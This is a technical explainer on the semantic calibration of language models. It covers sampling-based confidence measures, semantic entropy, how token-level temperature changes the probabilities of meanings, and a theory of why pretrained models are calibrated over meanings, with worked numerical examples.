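The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "It's Paris" 0.20, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other wrong answers. The first three strings have the same meaning, so the probability of that meaning is their sum, 0.60. Choosing the most likely single string would give the wrong answer, "Lyon".

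Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely semantic class, here 0.60. Sorting strings into classes turns the language model into a classifier over meanings, so the definition of confidence calibration applies unchanged. Among questions where the most likely meaning has probability 0.7, that meaning should be right 70 per cent of the time. Class-wise calibration is harder to apply, because it is measured for one class across many inputs, and a class such as "Paris" is a possible answer to very few questions.

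Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, and an answer can be longer than that. Sampling gives an estimate instead. When a model generates answers at temperature 1, it produces each string with the probability it assigns to that string, so the share of sampled answers that fall into a class estimates the total probability of that class.

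### From repeated answers to a confidence

The first step is to ask the model the same question m times. Lamb and colleagues draw ten answers per question, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws 50. The sampling settings determine whether the share of answers with each meaning reflects the model's own distribution or an altered one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at every step, so their shares reflect a slightly altered distribution.

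The second step is to group the answers by meaning. A common test is mutual entailment, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Implication in one direction is not enough, because "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but doesn't mean the same thing. The test also has to take the question into account. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

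Farquhar and colleagues take the answers one by one and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two imply each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. For the comparisons, they tried DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and several general-purpose models, and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements. Lamb and colleagues use a version of DeBERTa. Grouping takes little compute compared with generating the answers, which requires ten full runs of the language model for ten samples.

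To group answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead uses a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to extract a short answer from each full-sentence one. For questions outside mathematics, the same model then determines whether two short answers are equivalent, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are grouped together. For mathematical questions, a program puts the short answers in a standard format and compares the numbers or formulas directly.

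The third step is to compute each group's share and take the largest share as the model's confidence. The last step is to check the top group against a reference answer. Each question then has one confidence and one outcome, right or wrong, and ECE, smECE and AUROC require only these two values. Like ECE, the ACE that Lamb and colleagues report covers only the top group.

### Counting answers or weighing them

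The simplest measure is the group's share of the samples, which Lamb and colleagues call empirical semantic confidence (E-SC):

E-SC(C) = (number of answers in group C) / m

Likelihood-based semantic confidence (L-SC) also uses the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. Each group's score is

s(C) = Σ P(y | x)^(1/|y|), for all sampled answers y in C

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing each score by the total over all groups gives L-SC.

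The exponent 1/|y| turns the string's probability into the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Without it, long answers would get very little weight. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer only 0.12, but the length-normalised value is 0.9 for both. Farquhar and colleagues use the same correction and admit that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

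Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia can produce only four strings. Each token count includes the final token that ends the answer.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalised | Times drawn in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | 0.36 | 0.600 | 3 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 5 | 0.30 | 0.786 | 3 |
| "Sydney" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 3 |
| "Melbourne" | 2 | 0.09 | 0.300 | 1 |

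The model's probability for Canberra is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Six of the ten samples mean Canberra, so E-SC is 0.60. For L-SC, the Canberra group scores 3 × 0.600 + 3 × 0.786 = 4.16, Sydney scores 1.50 and Melbourne 0.30. The total is 5.96, so L-SC for Canberra is 4.16 / 5.96 = 0.70.

With more samples, E-SC would approach the true value of 0.66, but L-SC would approach 0.75. L-SC counts likelihood twice, because sampling already favours likely answers and L-SC then gives them extra weight. Farquhar and colleagues state that count-based and likelihood-based estimates agree in the limit of many samples. This is true if the likelihood-based estimate uses full string probabilities and includes each distinct string once, but not for L-SC as defined here.

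L-SC does have the practical advantage of separating some questions that E-SC leaves tied. With ten samples, E-SC can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, so many questions tie. When all ten answers to a question have the same meaning, both measures give a confidence of 1, however unlikely each answer was, so neither can separate such questions.

Lamb and colleagues add five measures of their own, all rescaled to sum to 1 over the groups:

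- Mean likelihood (ML-SC) divides a group's L-SC score by the number of answers in the group.
- Internal consistency (IC-SC) multiplies the L-SC score by e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the likelihoods within the group after rescaling them to sum to 1.
- The Bayesian measure (B-SC) multiplies the group's share by the length-normalised likelihoods of all its answers.
- The tempered Bayesian measure (T-SC) raises the B-SC score to the power 1/α, where α is a positive constant.
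- The Gibbs measure (G-SC) raises only the likelihoods to the power α and leaves the share alone.

Applied to the ten samples above, with α = 0.5 where it is needed, the seven measures give these results.

| Measure | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SC | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| L-SC | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ML-SC | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| IC-SC | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| B-SC | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
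| T-SC | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| G-SC | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The confidence in the answer "Canberra" ranges from 0.46 to 0.70 for the same ten answers, depending on the measure. At most one of these numbers can be calibrated for a given kind of question, so anyone who claims that a model is semantically calibrated needs to specify the measure.

Some of the new measures behave oddly. Lamb and colleagues intend IC-SC to penalise groups whose answers have different likelihoods, but entropy is highest when the likelihoods are equal. In that case, e^(−H) is one divided by the number of answers, and IC-SC is the same as ML-SC. B-SC multiplies more numbers below 1 for a larger group, so it can give a rare answer more confidence than a common one. If nine answers agree, one differs and each has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.6, B-SC gives the nine a combined 0.13 and the other answer 0.87. This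 may be why Lamb and colleagues found lower accuracy on one data set when B-SC or G-SC chose the answer.

Of the seven measures, only E-SC estimates the probability of a meaning as defined at the start. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses it for all its results. The choice of measure often matters less in practice than in the example, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer has high confidence by every measure. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Lamb and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the measures at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

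### Semantic entropy

Before researchers studied the calibration of these probabilities, they used them mainly to detect likely errors. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups C

The Canberra samples have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their semantic entropy is 0.90. Treating the four strings as four separate answers would give 1.31. The difference is much greater if a model words one answer in ten different ways, because the entropy over strings is then log 10, or 2.30, while the semantic entropy is zero.

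Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six instruct models and five data sets, with answers about a sentence long. Its average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states also reached 0.69. The version of semantic entropy that uses only counts did about as well as the one that uses likelihoods.

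The method is meant to find wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, called confabulations. A model that has learned a common misconception may instead repeat it in every sample. Its semantic entropy is then zero and its semantic confidence is 1, even though the answer is wrong. Drawing more samples cannot reveal such an error, because the samples accurately reflect the model's distribution.

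Semantic entropy can't be calibrated because it isn't a probability that the answer is right. An entropy of 0.90 is not a prediction of 90 per cent accuracy, or of any other accuracy, and entropy exceeds 1 when four or more meanings are equally likely. Confidence, the probability of the most likely meaning, also can't be calculated from entropy alone. Meaning probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.77, 0.115, 0.115) both give an entropy of about 0.7, but the confidence is 0.5 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

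AUROC can't fill this gap because it depends only on the order of the scores. Farquhar and colleagues' other main metric also depends only on order. It measures accuracy on the questions left after a system declines those with the highest entropy, averaged over different numbers of refusals. To turn an entropy into a probability that an answer is right, one would have to fit a curve to questions with known answers.

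Early work on semantic entropy also measured uncertainty and accuracy on different outputs. Farquhar and colleagues compute entropy from samples at temperature 1 but judge accuracy on one further answer, generated at temperature 0.1, which may not belong to the largest group. Lamb and colleagues instead take the final answer from the top group and report that this generally improves AUROC, though their results at temperature 1 are mixed. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with entropy computed from counts, the change raises AUROC from 0.755 to 0.766 on trivia questions but lowers it from 0.590 to 0.569 on questions about a given passage. The case for the change is clearer for calibration, because a confidence must refer to the same answer that the user checks.

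Grouping answers into semantic classes also presupposes that each answer makes a single claim. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace but disagree on the career, so they are neither equivalent nor entirely different. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions to score each claim rather than the whole biography.

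### Error from sampling

Even with perfect grouping, a small number of samples gives only a rough estimate. If a meaning has probability p, its share of m samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / m)

At p = 0.6, this is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The largest share is also too high on average. If a class is chosen before sampling, the errors in its share average out to zero. But the user picks the class after seeing the samples, and a class is more likely to have the largest share when it is overrepresented by chance.

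| Model's probabilities | True confidence | Average largest share, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ten meanings at 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The bias is worst when the model spreads its probability over many meanings, so sampling can make a model look overconfident on the questions where it is least certain. More samples reduce the bias, and for an even split between two meanings, the average largest share falls to 0.56 with 50 samples. Sampling can also misidentify the model's most likely meaning. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and ten samples, the less likely meaning appears more often 17 per cent of the time, and the two tie another 20 per cent of the time.

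Sampling noise also adds to the measured calibration error even when it is unbiased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 on every question. With ten samples per question, all the answers agree on 35 per cent of questions, where measured confidence is 1.0 but accuracy is still 0.9. On another 39 per cent, nine of the ten answers agree, so measured confidence matches accuracy at 0.9. On the rest, measured confidence is 0.8 or lower, although accuracy is still about 0.9. With a separate bin for each possible confidence value, ECE would be about 7 percentage points with ten samples and 3 with 50, however many questions the test included. Wider bins would hide some of this error.

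Published calibration errors based on different numbers of samples are therefore not directly comparable. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions. Calibration error fell as the number rose, mostly over the first ten samples, while AUROC hardly changed. These sampling effects would produce part of that fall in any model, so it need not mean that the model's own probabilities were better than the smallest samples suggested.

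### Errors in grouping and checking

Splitting one meaning into two groups makes the model look less confident, and merging two meanings makes it look more confident. Lamb and colleagues audited their groupings on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten answers each. Claude 4.5 judged whether each group held a single meaning and whether different groups had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgements. They estimated that the grouping was 94 per cent accurate, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way because the sample was small. Most of the errors were splits between different wordings of "I don't know".

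That accuracy is for short answers and a method that already included some fixes. Entailment models often treat "20" and "twenty" as different answers, so Lamb and colleagues first convert number words to digits. The models can make the opposite mistake with dates, treating "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988" as equivalent. Converting every date to one standard format prevents this.

Other cases have no single correct grouping. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. Their method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were consistent and the reference answer was 1998. If six answers out of ten gave only the year and four gave the full date, the confidence would be 0.6 under strict equivalence and 1.0 if the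 year were enough. The appropriate figure depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

Errors in comparing an answer with the reference can also change the measured accuracy, but they don't affect the confidence. Lamb and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference word for word or passes either of two text-similarity tests. On trivia questions, this procedure agreed with an entailment model 91 per cent of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show which was right in the other 9 per cent, and if the mistakes all went in one direction, the measured accuracy could be off by as much as 9 points.

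They draw up to four answers from the top group and count the group as right if any one of them passes, which makes the test more lenient. This keeps one awkward wording from failing a correct group, but it also gives a wrong group up to four chances to pass. If the text check accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers and its mistakes were independent, it would accept 19 per cent of wrong groups with four answers each. The real increase is probably smaller, because answers in the same group tend to be worded alike and so pass or fail together.

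## How does a temperature applied to tokens change the probabilities of meanings?

A temperature acts directly on the classes in a classifier, but in a language model it acts on the next-token logits at every step of generation. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Because of this sum, several guarantees that hold for a classifier fail for meanings, even if strings are grouped by meaning perfectly and samples are unlimited.

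### The most likely meaning can change

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token. It gives "No" a probability of 0.40 and gives 0.10 to each of six ways of agreeing: "Yes", "yes", "Yeah", "Yep", "True" and "Correct". Agreement is therefore more likely than disagreement, at 0.60 to 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, disagreement has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and agreement has a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so disagreement becomes more likely, at 0.73 to 0.27.

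| T | A, one wording | B, six wordings | B in a two-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The classifier in the last column starts from the same probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40, but has only one class per answer, so B stays ahead at every temperature. In the language model, the lead changes at a temperature of about 0.77. If "yes" is the right answer, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the model's top answer from right to wrong. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the language model more confident in B, while the classifier becomes less confident in it.

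A short formula separates the two effects. Write β for 1/T, and suppose that meaning A has n_A equally likely one-token wordings and meaning B has n_B. Then

log(P_B(T) / P_A(T)) = β × log(P_B / P_A) + (1 − β) × log(n_B / n_A)

The first term is ordinary temperature scaling. The second is an offset that shifts probability toward the meaning with more wordings when T is above 1 and toward the meaning with fewer when T is below 1. The offset is zero when both meanings have the same number of wordings, so prompts that ask for a one-word answer should make a language model behave more like a classifier. If the wordings are not equally likely, the formula still holds with an effective number of wordings in place of n. Unlike the fitted offsets in vector scaling, this one depends only on the number of wordings for each answer, and it differs from question to question. A reply such as "I don't know"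 has many wordings, so it would tend to gain probability at high temperatures.

The same effect makes high temperatures risky when a model has a large vocabulary. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest equally, T = 2 lowers the right token's probability to 0.09, compared with 0.75 if a single unsuitable token held the remaining 0.1.

Temperature can also change discrimination, because it can change how questions rank by confidence. This can happen even when each question has only two meanings, whereas temperature never changes how a two-class classifier ranks its inputs. At T = 0.8, confidence on the question above falls from 0.60 to 0.51. On another question, with one wording per meaning and probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, confidence rises from 0.58 to 0.60. If the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second, AUROC for the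 pair falls from 1 to 0.

Lamb and colleagues recommend temperature scaling partly because it preserves the ranking of tokens by probability, while a separate weight for each token can change that ranking. But in the yes-or-no example, changing the temperature can change which meaning is more probable even though the ranking of the seven tokens stays the same. Their argument works better when each meaning has one dominant wording.

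Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured reversals of this kind for whole solutions instead of single tokens. They drew eight solutions per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and chose the most common answer. They then repeated the vote, weighting each solution by the cube of its probability, which imitates a temperature of 0.25 applied to whole solutions. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell most for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition mathematics, from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent.

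Some of that drop probably occurs because cubing the probabilities of long solutions can leave one solution with nearly all the weight, which effectively removes the vote. But 15.7 per cent is also below the 21.5 per cent the model scored with a single random solution, so its most probable solutions were worse than its typical ones. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the weighting raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464. The correct answer's typical lead over the strongest wrong answer nevertheless fell from 0.132 to −0.072, because the wrong answer gained more.

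### Tempering tokens is not tempering whole answers

Yang and colleagues changed the probabilities of whole solutions, whereas a language model's temperature setting works on one token at a time. The two methods give different results for answers longer than one token. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. If four equally likely endings can follow *a* and only one can follow *b*, there are five possible strings, four with probability 0.15 and one with probability 0.40.

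At T = 0.5, token-level tempering squares the probabilities of *a* and *b*, 0.6 and 0.4, and rescales them, which raises the probability of *a* to 0.69. Sequence-level tempering squares the probabilities of the five strings instead. The four strings that begin with *a* then have a total weight of 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, and the one that begins with *b* has 0.40² = 0.16, so the probability of *a* falls to 0.36. At T = 2, token-level tempering lowers the probability of *a* to 0.55, while sequence-level tempering raises it to 0.71.

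The cause is the rescaling. Token-level tempering divides by a new total at every step, so a string s of n tokens gets the probability

P_token(s) = P(s)^β / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the next-token probabilities at step t raised to the power β. Sequence-level tempering divides every P(s)^β by the same total. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the two agree only if the product of the Zs is the same for every string. In the example at T = 0.5, Z₂ is 0.25 after *a* and 1 after *b*.

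*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the difference as a power of a sum against a sum of powers. Token-level tempering adds up the probabilities of the strings that follow a first token and then raises the sum to a power, while sequence-level tempering raises each string's probability to a power before adding. Below T = 1, token-level tempering therefore favours a first token that leads to many strings, even if each is unlikely, while sequence-level tempering favours one that leads to a few likely strings. As T approaches zero in the example, token-level tempering always chooses *a* and so produces a string whose probability before tempering was 0.15, although the string that begins with *b* had probability 0.40.

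The same token-level temperature can therefore raise or lower the probability of a meaning, depending on where in the answer its wordings begin to differ. In the yes-or-no example, the six wordings of B are six different first tokens, and T = 0.5 lowers B from 0.60 to 0.27. Suppose instead that B has six longer wordings, still at 0.10 each, that all begin with the same token. That token has a probability of 0.60, and T = 0.5 raises B to 0.69.

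Different meanings can also share a first token. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant replies, so "tap" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word. If the irrelevant replies count as one token, a token-level temperature of 0.5 gives each "tap" action 0.39 and "close door" 0.20. Applying the same temperature to whole sequences would give all three actions 0.32.

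The gap between the two kinds of tempering can grow with the length of the answer. In the example with *a* and *b*, the KL divergence between the two tempered distributions is 0.23 at T = 0.5, and it would be 2.3 for an answer with ten such independent choices. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that, for at least one possible model, a similar gap grows linearly with length when sampling discards unlikely tokens instead of changing the temperature.

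Sequence-level tempering is hard to carry out. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) write the next-token probabilities under sequence-level tempering as the token-level ones multiplied by a look-ahead factor and rescaled. A token's factor is the sum of P(ending)^β over every ending that could follow it, and real answers have far too many possible endings to add up.

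The existing approximations mostly aim to improve answers rather than calibration. Shih and colleagues train the model further on texts weighted by P(s)^(β − 1), so that its ordinary samples roughly follow the tempered distribution. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite an answer from a random point onward and accept or reject each new version according to its probability. Talwar and colleagues found that samplers of this type do not match their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. One such sampler extends 64 partial answers in parallel and periodically copies those with the most weight. Within 64 tokens, the weights had become so uneven that the effective sample size was only about eight, and the final answers had just six distinct beginnings among them.

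With short answers, one can estimate the probabilities of meanings at a sequence-level temperature T by sampling at temperature 1 and giving each answer y the weight P(y | x)^(1/T − 1). At T = 0.5, that weight is the answer's own probability, so the likelihood-based measure L-SC would estimate the probabilities of meanings at that temperature if it left out the correction for length. An overconfident model usually needs a temperature above 1, where the least likely answers get the largest weights and make the estimate noisy.

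Even exact sequence-level tempering can change the ranking of the meanings. It is ordinary temperature scaling of a classifier whose classes are strings, so it preserves only the ranking of the strings. Token-level tempering doesn't guarantee even that, because it preserves only the ranking of the possible next tokens after each prefix (the text up to that point). The two methods are identical when every answer is one token long, as in the yes-or-no example, where the most probable meaning still changes from B to A.

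### A higher temperature can make answers less varied

People often raise a language model's temperature to get more varied text. Raising the temperature makes each of a classifier's predictions less certain, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can reduce uncertainty when text is generated token by token. The example with *a* and *b* is one such case.

| T | Entropy of the answer, token-level | Entropy of the answer, sequence-level |
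|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.59 |

Lowering a token-level temperature makes the first token more predictable by favouring *a*. But *a* has four possible endings, and favouring it adds more uncertainty about the ending than it removes about the first token.

Mattei and Loureiro's example has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is almost always 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the pair's entropy by 2 per cent, from 1.077 to 1.053. They leave open how much this matters in real language models, but they cite *Is temperature the creativity parameter of large language models?*, in which Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) found a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity.

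Raising the temperature can also reduce the variety of meanings while increasing the variety of wordings. In the yes-or-no example, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the entropy over the seven tokens from 1.75 to 1.91 but lowers the semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.56. A semantic entropy threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore not suit another.

### A low token error can hide a large answer error

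Suppose a model replies "The capital city of the country in question is Canberra", with one token per word. The first nine tokens are filler, and only the last, the content token, decides whether the answer is right. Suppose also that, over many such replies, the model is perfectly calibrated on the filler tokens but has a confidence of 0.9 in the content token, which is right only 60 per cent of the time. Token-level ECE is (9 × 0 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.03, which looks excellent even though the error in the confidence that matters to the user is 0.30.

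A temperature fitted to all the tokens would barely reduce this error. Suppose the nine filler tokens each have a confidence of 0.9 and one alternative, like the content token, but are right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy across all ten tokens is then 87 per cent, so log-loss is lowest at T = 1.16, which lowers the content token's confidence only to 0.87. Calibrating that token alone would require T = 5.4. The problem is milder for short answers: with one filler token instead of nine, the fitted temperature would be 2 and the content token's confidence would fall to 0.75.

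Lamb and colleagues reasonably argue that a single temperature resists overfitting to filler tokens, unlike adaptive temperature scaling. But filler tokens can still dominate the average loss and keep the single temperature close to the value that works best for those tokens.

A broader measure of token calibration does not help much, because most tokens in a text are filler. *Full-ECE* (2024) argues that ordinary ECE suits language models poorly because it measures only the top token's calibration, while sampling can draw any token in the vocabulary, and proposes a measure that covers the whole distribution.

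Token scores also tend to leave out the effects of the model's own mistakes. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022), which studies models that translate requests into programs, measures token accuracy by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. When a model writes an answer by itself, it predicts later tokens from text that includes its earlier mistakes.

Small errors in confidence can also accumulate when every token must be right, as in a long calculation. Suppose a model is 99 per cent confident in each of 20 tokens, but each is right only 97 per cent of the time when the earlier ones are right, an error of 0.02 per token. The model's confidence in the whole string is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, but its accuracy is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

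Something similar happens when base models write long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' next-token predictions while they generated text with their log-loss on text by people. In a model that matched human text, the two would be equal at every position. Instead, entropy rose as the generated text got longer, while log-loss stayed flat or fell slightly. On encyclopedia articles and stories, models with about 70 billion parameters were hardly better than small ones. In theory, a sequence-level temperature could make entropy and log-loss match without increasing log-loss, but nobody can compute it for real texts. The texts were up to 1,024 tokens long, so the results are weaker evidence about short factual answers.

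### When token probabilities do settle the matter

A model's next-token probabilities guarantee the right probabilities for meanings in one case, when they are exactly right after every possible prefix. Multiplying them then gives the right probability for each string, and adding the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning gives the right probability for that meaning. "Right" here means matching the distribution of answers in the source of the reference answers. If 30 per cent of the answers in that source repeat a misconception, an exact model assigns the misconception a probability of 0.3.

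The guarantee also holds approximately. Grouping strings into meanings cannot increase the KL divergence from the true distribution, and the divergence for whole strings is the total extra log-loss over all their tokens. If the extra log-loss is 0.02 per answer, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any meaning is off by at most √(0.02 / 2) = 0.10 on average. For a ten-token answer, keeping the total to 0.02 requires an average extra log-loss of at most 0.002 per token.

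Calibration is a much weaker condition on token probabilities than exactness. Suppose the right answer is "New York" for 60 per cent of a set of questions and "Los Angeles" for the rest, and the model cannot distinguish the questions. It gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. For the second token it gives "York" 0.6 and "Angeles" 0.4, whatever the first token was. Both predictions match the frequencies in the reference answers, so the token calibration error is zero. But the model gives its top answer, "New York", a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Almost half of the model's answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

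A competent model would not make such a basic mistake. The example works because calibration averages over prefixes, whereas an exact model would give "York" a probability of 1 after "New".

Calibrated meanings don't imply calibrated tokens either. A model that gives every city the right probability but always writes "It's Paris" where the reference answers have "Paris" has a large token-level calibration error despite having no semantic calibration error.

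Changing the confidence in one meaning, and nothing else, means multiplying the probability of every string with that meaning by the same factor c and then rescaling. A language model has to do this through its next-token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* shows that the necessary change is a simple reweighting of the candidate tokens, which comes to

new weight of token v = P(v) × (1 + (c − 1) × g(v))

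where g(v) is the probability that the answer will end up with that meaning if v comes next. For example, suppose two first tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the top meaning follows 90 per cent of the time after one and 30 per cent of the time after the other. The confidence in that meaning is 0.60. Lowering it to 0.50 requires c = 2/3, which changes the probabilities of the two tokens to 0.44 and 0.56.

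No temperature can make that correction, because the two tokens start with equal probabilities. A base model could still learn to make it during pretraining if it can predict which meaning each token is likely to lead to.

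## When are language models calibrated over meanings without correction?

The probabilities a language model assigns to whole meanings often match how frequently those meanings are right. There is no obvious reason they should, because pretraining rewards the model only for predicting the next token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models need almost no correction when they answer questions directly. They also propose an explanation, which predicts where this calibration should fail.

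### Calibration for any grouping of answers

The explanation starts with a function B that takes a question and an answer and returns one of K classes. As with semantic classes, the model's probability π(k | x) for class k on question x is the total probability of the strings in that class. Let k* be the most probable class. B also sorts the reference answer y into a class. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value v that its confidence takes,

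P(B(x, y) = k* | π(k* | x) = v) = v

If B groups answers by meaning, this is the confidence calibration of meanings from the earlier section. But B can be any function, such as one that returns the option letter in a multiple-choice test, the exact string, or the language of the answer. A model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another, and the theory is meant to predict which.

### Miscalibration leaves log-loss to be saved

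Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in its top meaning on some questions, but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Multiplying the probability of every string with the top meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6. This correction raises the reference answer's log-loss by 0.154 when the top meaning is right, because the answer loses probability, and lowers it by 0.288 when the top meaning is wrong, because the answer gains probability. The model's average loss therefore falls by about 0.023 (0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023). The wording of the answers makes no difference, because all strings with the same meaning change by the same factor.

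The general case works the same way. Take the questions with confidence v, let a be the accuracy on them, and multiply the strings in the top class by e^τ. The average log-loss changes by

ln(v·e^τ + 1 − v) − a·τ

At τ = 0, the derivative of this expression is v − a. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident. If v equals a, no τ lowers the loss, because the expression is convex.

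Theorem 7 in the paper covers all confidence values at once by letting τ be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. The theorem states that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if it satisfies local loss optimality, meaning that no reweighting of this kind lowers its expected log-loss. This holds for every model, grouping B and distribution of questions.

A further theorem covers models that are only roughly calibrated. It shows that the best reweighting lowers log-loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. If the error is 0.10, reweighting can therefore reduce the loss by at least 0.02 per answer, but if the error is 0.03, the possible reduction may be only 0.0018. The argument thus gives a clear reason to expect training to remove large errors, but only a very weak reason to expect it to remove small ones.

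### What a model has to predict before it answers

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement in loss that the model could easily learn, since Theorem 7 does not show this for any real model. The assumption is fairly mild, because a model can satisfy it even when its loss is far above the minimum. They support it with a theorem from *Loss minimization yields multicalibration for large neural networks* (2024). Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks yields a model that those corrections would not improve. The theorem does not prove the assumption for language models, because their training does not find the exact minimum.

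The assumption would also explain why image classifiers are so often overconfident and base language models are not. Developers of image classifiers care about classification errors and often keep training while log-loss on new data rises, whereas developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

The remaining question is whether the reweighting is easy to learn. The previous section showed how it changes the next-token probabilities. The change for each token depends on g, the probability that the answer will have the top meaning if that token comes next. Theorem 10 proves that, given g at each step and the overall confidence, a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the new probabilities. The theorem concerns what a network can represent, so it does not show that training would find the circuit.

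The hard part is therefore predicting g. For a question about the capital of France, a model can plausibly estimate before its first token that 70 per cent of its answers would mean Paris. It only needs to predict what it will write, not whether Paris is right. This is much harder for a long calculation, because the opening words of a solution reveal little about the number at the end. A model that could reliably predict that number would not need to write out the steps.

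Nakkiran and colleagues made two simplifications to get a condition they could test. They considered only the prediction at the start of the answer, which is probably the hardest one, and they required the model to predict its whole distribution over meanings instead of only the top probability. They claim that a base model will be calibrated over meanings on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution over meanings from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without reference answers.

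| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no saving from reweighting the top class | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned saving | Assumed, with a theorem about a related setting |
| The reweighting is easy if the model can predict its own answers | Proved for representing it, conjectured for learning it |
| A prediction at the start of the answer is enough | Simplification, supported by experiments |

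Familiarity matters because the log-loss argument applies to the text the model trained on. Models are not pretrained only on trivia questions, so the theory assumes that pretraining data is broad enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. The theory does not predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because much ordinary text repeats those misconceptions.

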